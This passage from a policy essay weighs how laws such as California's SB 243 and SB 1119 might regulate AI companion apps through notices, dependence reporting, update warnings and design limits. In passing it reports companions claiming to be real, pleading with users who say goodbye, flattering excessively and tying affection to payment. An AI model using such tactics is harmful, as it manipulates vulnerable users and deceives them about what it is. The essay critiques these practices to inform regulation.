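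This argument supports a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever the user asks. It doesn't support repeating the notice every three hours to someone who already understands it and is therefore no longer deceived. Repetition would have to be justified by evidence that it helps people, and so far there is little. Honesty also requires that companions not claim to be real, as some in Chen and Hiniker's interviews did, even if a notice appears in small print above the chat. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures against such claims when the user is a child, but SB 243 has no similar rule for adults.

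### Explaining the machine and the business behind it

If users already know that a companion is an AI, a more useful notice would tell them something else, such as how it works, which North Carolina's bill would require. Much of the bill's proposed wording is accurate, and "a statistical model designed to mimic conversation" is a fair short description. The flat statement that companions aren't sentient is less certain, and it could become false without anyone noticing while the law still required companies to make it.

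California's approach to sentience is easier to defend. SB 1119 bars companion AIs from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion when they talk to children, but it doesn't require them to deny it.

A duty to disclose purpose would be new. A company might have to state which measures it uses to decide whether to release an update, such as "average minutes per day" or "subscriptions renewed". Smith and colleagues' labels suggest that such information can matter, but those labels appeared next to particular messages, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably have no effect.

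Companies would also choose harmless wording if they could. "We aim to create engaging experiences" is true of almost any app, so the user learns nothing from it. A regulator could prevent this by setting a standard form and requiring an executive to sign it, as companies already do with their financial accounts. The app could show the user one line from the form when she pays and when she tries to leave, since her interests and the company's are most likely to differ then. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would weaken a bond, but it would at least let her choose between companions based on what the companies disclose.

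### Publishing how dependent users become

Companies could also report how their products affect users. SB 243 requires annual public reports from July 2027, but they won't cover dependence. A company must state how many times it referred users to crisis services and describe its procedures for responding to suicidal users. The report may contain only the information the law lists.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose one app has 10,000 users in crisis and detects 45% of them, while another has 5,000 and detects 90%. Both report 4,500 referrals, although the first misses 5,500 users and the second misses 500. Oduro proposes that companies also report how often their detection is wrong and how long it takes to hand a user over to a human.

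A useful report on attachment might give the share of users who talk for more than two hours a day, their average score on a short questionnaire about separation distress, and how often the companion responds to a goodbye with emotional pressure. Researchers have already used measures similar to the last two. The figures would not show that the product caused the distress, since lonely people may be more likely to choose certain apps. A change in the figures after an update would be more informative, because the users would be mostly the same people.

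Publishing these numbers has drawbacks. Once a figure is public, a company may improve the figure instead of the product, for example by sending people to a second app before they reach two hours. Measurement can also be intrusive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that looking for signs of suicide risk may mean analysing private conversations and storing sensitive information about mental health. A voluntary questionnaire for a random sample of users would avoid much of this intrusion, though the most attached users might not answer.

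Outside audits would make the reports more credible. SB 1119 requires the first child safety audits by 2029 but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. The exemption probably covers many of the apps built specifically for companionship. The full audit reports stay confidential, and the public gets a summary. JCOTS points out that governments and independent researchers also lack the companies' data, so a regulator may now know little more than the user does about whether a companion creates dependence.

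### Notice of changes

SB 1119 defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes how a companion functions or performs. From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing one, so they will know in advance that a change is coming. Legislators could use the same definition to require companies to notify users of all ages before such an update.

The message should arrive 60 days ahead, the same notice as for a retirement, unless the update fixes something dangerous. It should say what will change in terms users recognise, such as "replies may be shorter and less affectionate", and whether they can go back to the previous version. Oduro proposes that companies document model changes and report them to the authorities. That would help investigators, but it wouldn't warn users that their companion is about to change.

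Companies adjust their models constantly, so users could get too many warnings, and a user who gets one every week will stop reading them. SB 1119's definition lets companies judge which changes are material, but a change that engineers consider minor can matter a great deal to a user. Testing each update on a panel of long-term users and asking whether the companion still seems the same would give a better threshold than the size of the technical change.

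### Limiting the design where information does not protect

Some pressure works even on people who recognise it, and for this the law can limit how companions are designed instead of requiring a notice. SB 1119 does this for children by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Several of these rules cover documented tactics, such as pleading with users who say goodbye.

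The law also changes the default settings for children, which only a parent can alter. Memory of earlier conversations and push notifications are off, with some leeway on memory for users aged 16 and over. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day. If children respond as the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial did, the rules on flattery and claimed emotion may limit attachment more than switching off memory does.

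Lawmakers have been slower to limit what companions do with adults. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep companions from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging users to spend more time on the app, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version dropped this requirement and kept the notices. Adults may still benefit indirectly from SB 1119, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply most of the child protections to everyone.

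European law covers adults. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That threshold is high, and a companion that keeps a user talking for an extra minute with "one more thing" probably doesn't meet it on any single evening, even if it does this every night for years. Frei and Sparzynski describe a Vermont law that may fit that case better, because it targets designs that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use.

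Limits on how companions are designed raise objections that disclosure notices mostly avoid. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate in the United States over whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether users have a constitutional right to receive it. Terms such as "excessive praise" are also vague. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance could make a companion abrupt with a frightened teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Many adults also want an affectionate companion, and they are entitled to want one.

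JCOTS suggests leaving that choice to users but changing the default. Chatbots would flatter less, avoid imitating empathy and offer no romance unless an adult changed these settings. This respects people's wishes, though someone who changes the settings on the first evening is still relying on a first impression.

A narrower rule for adults would let companions be warm but forbid them from pressuring users whose wishes are clear. A companion would have to let a user leave when she says goodbye, and it couldn't make its affection depend on payment. JCOTS similarly proposes that leaving a chat or deleting an account should never be harder than staying. Such a rule wouldn't depend on what users know about language models, and regulators could enforce it without seeing internal documents, by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells.
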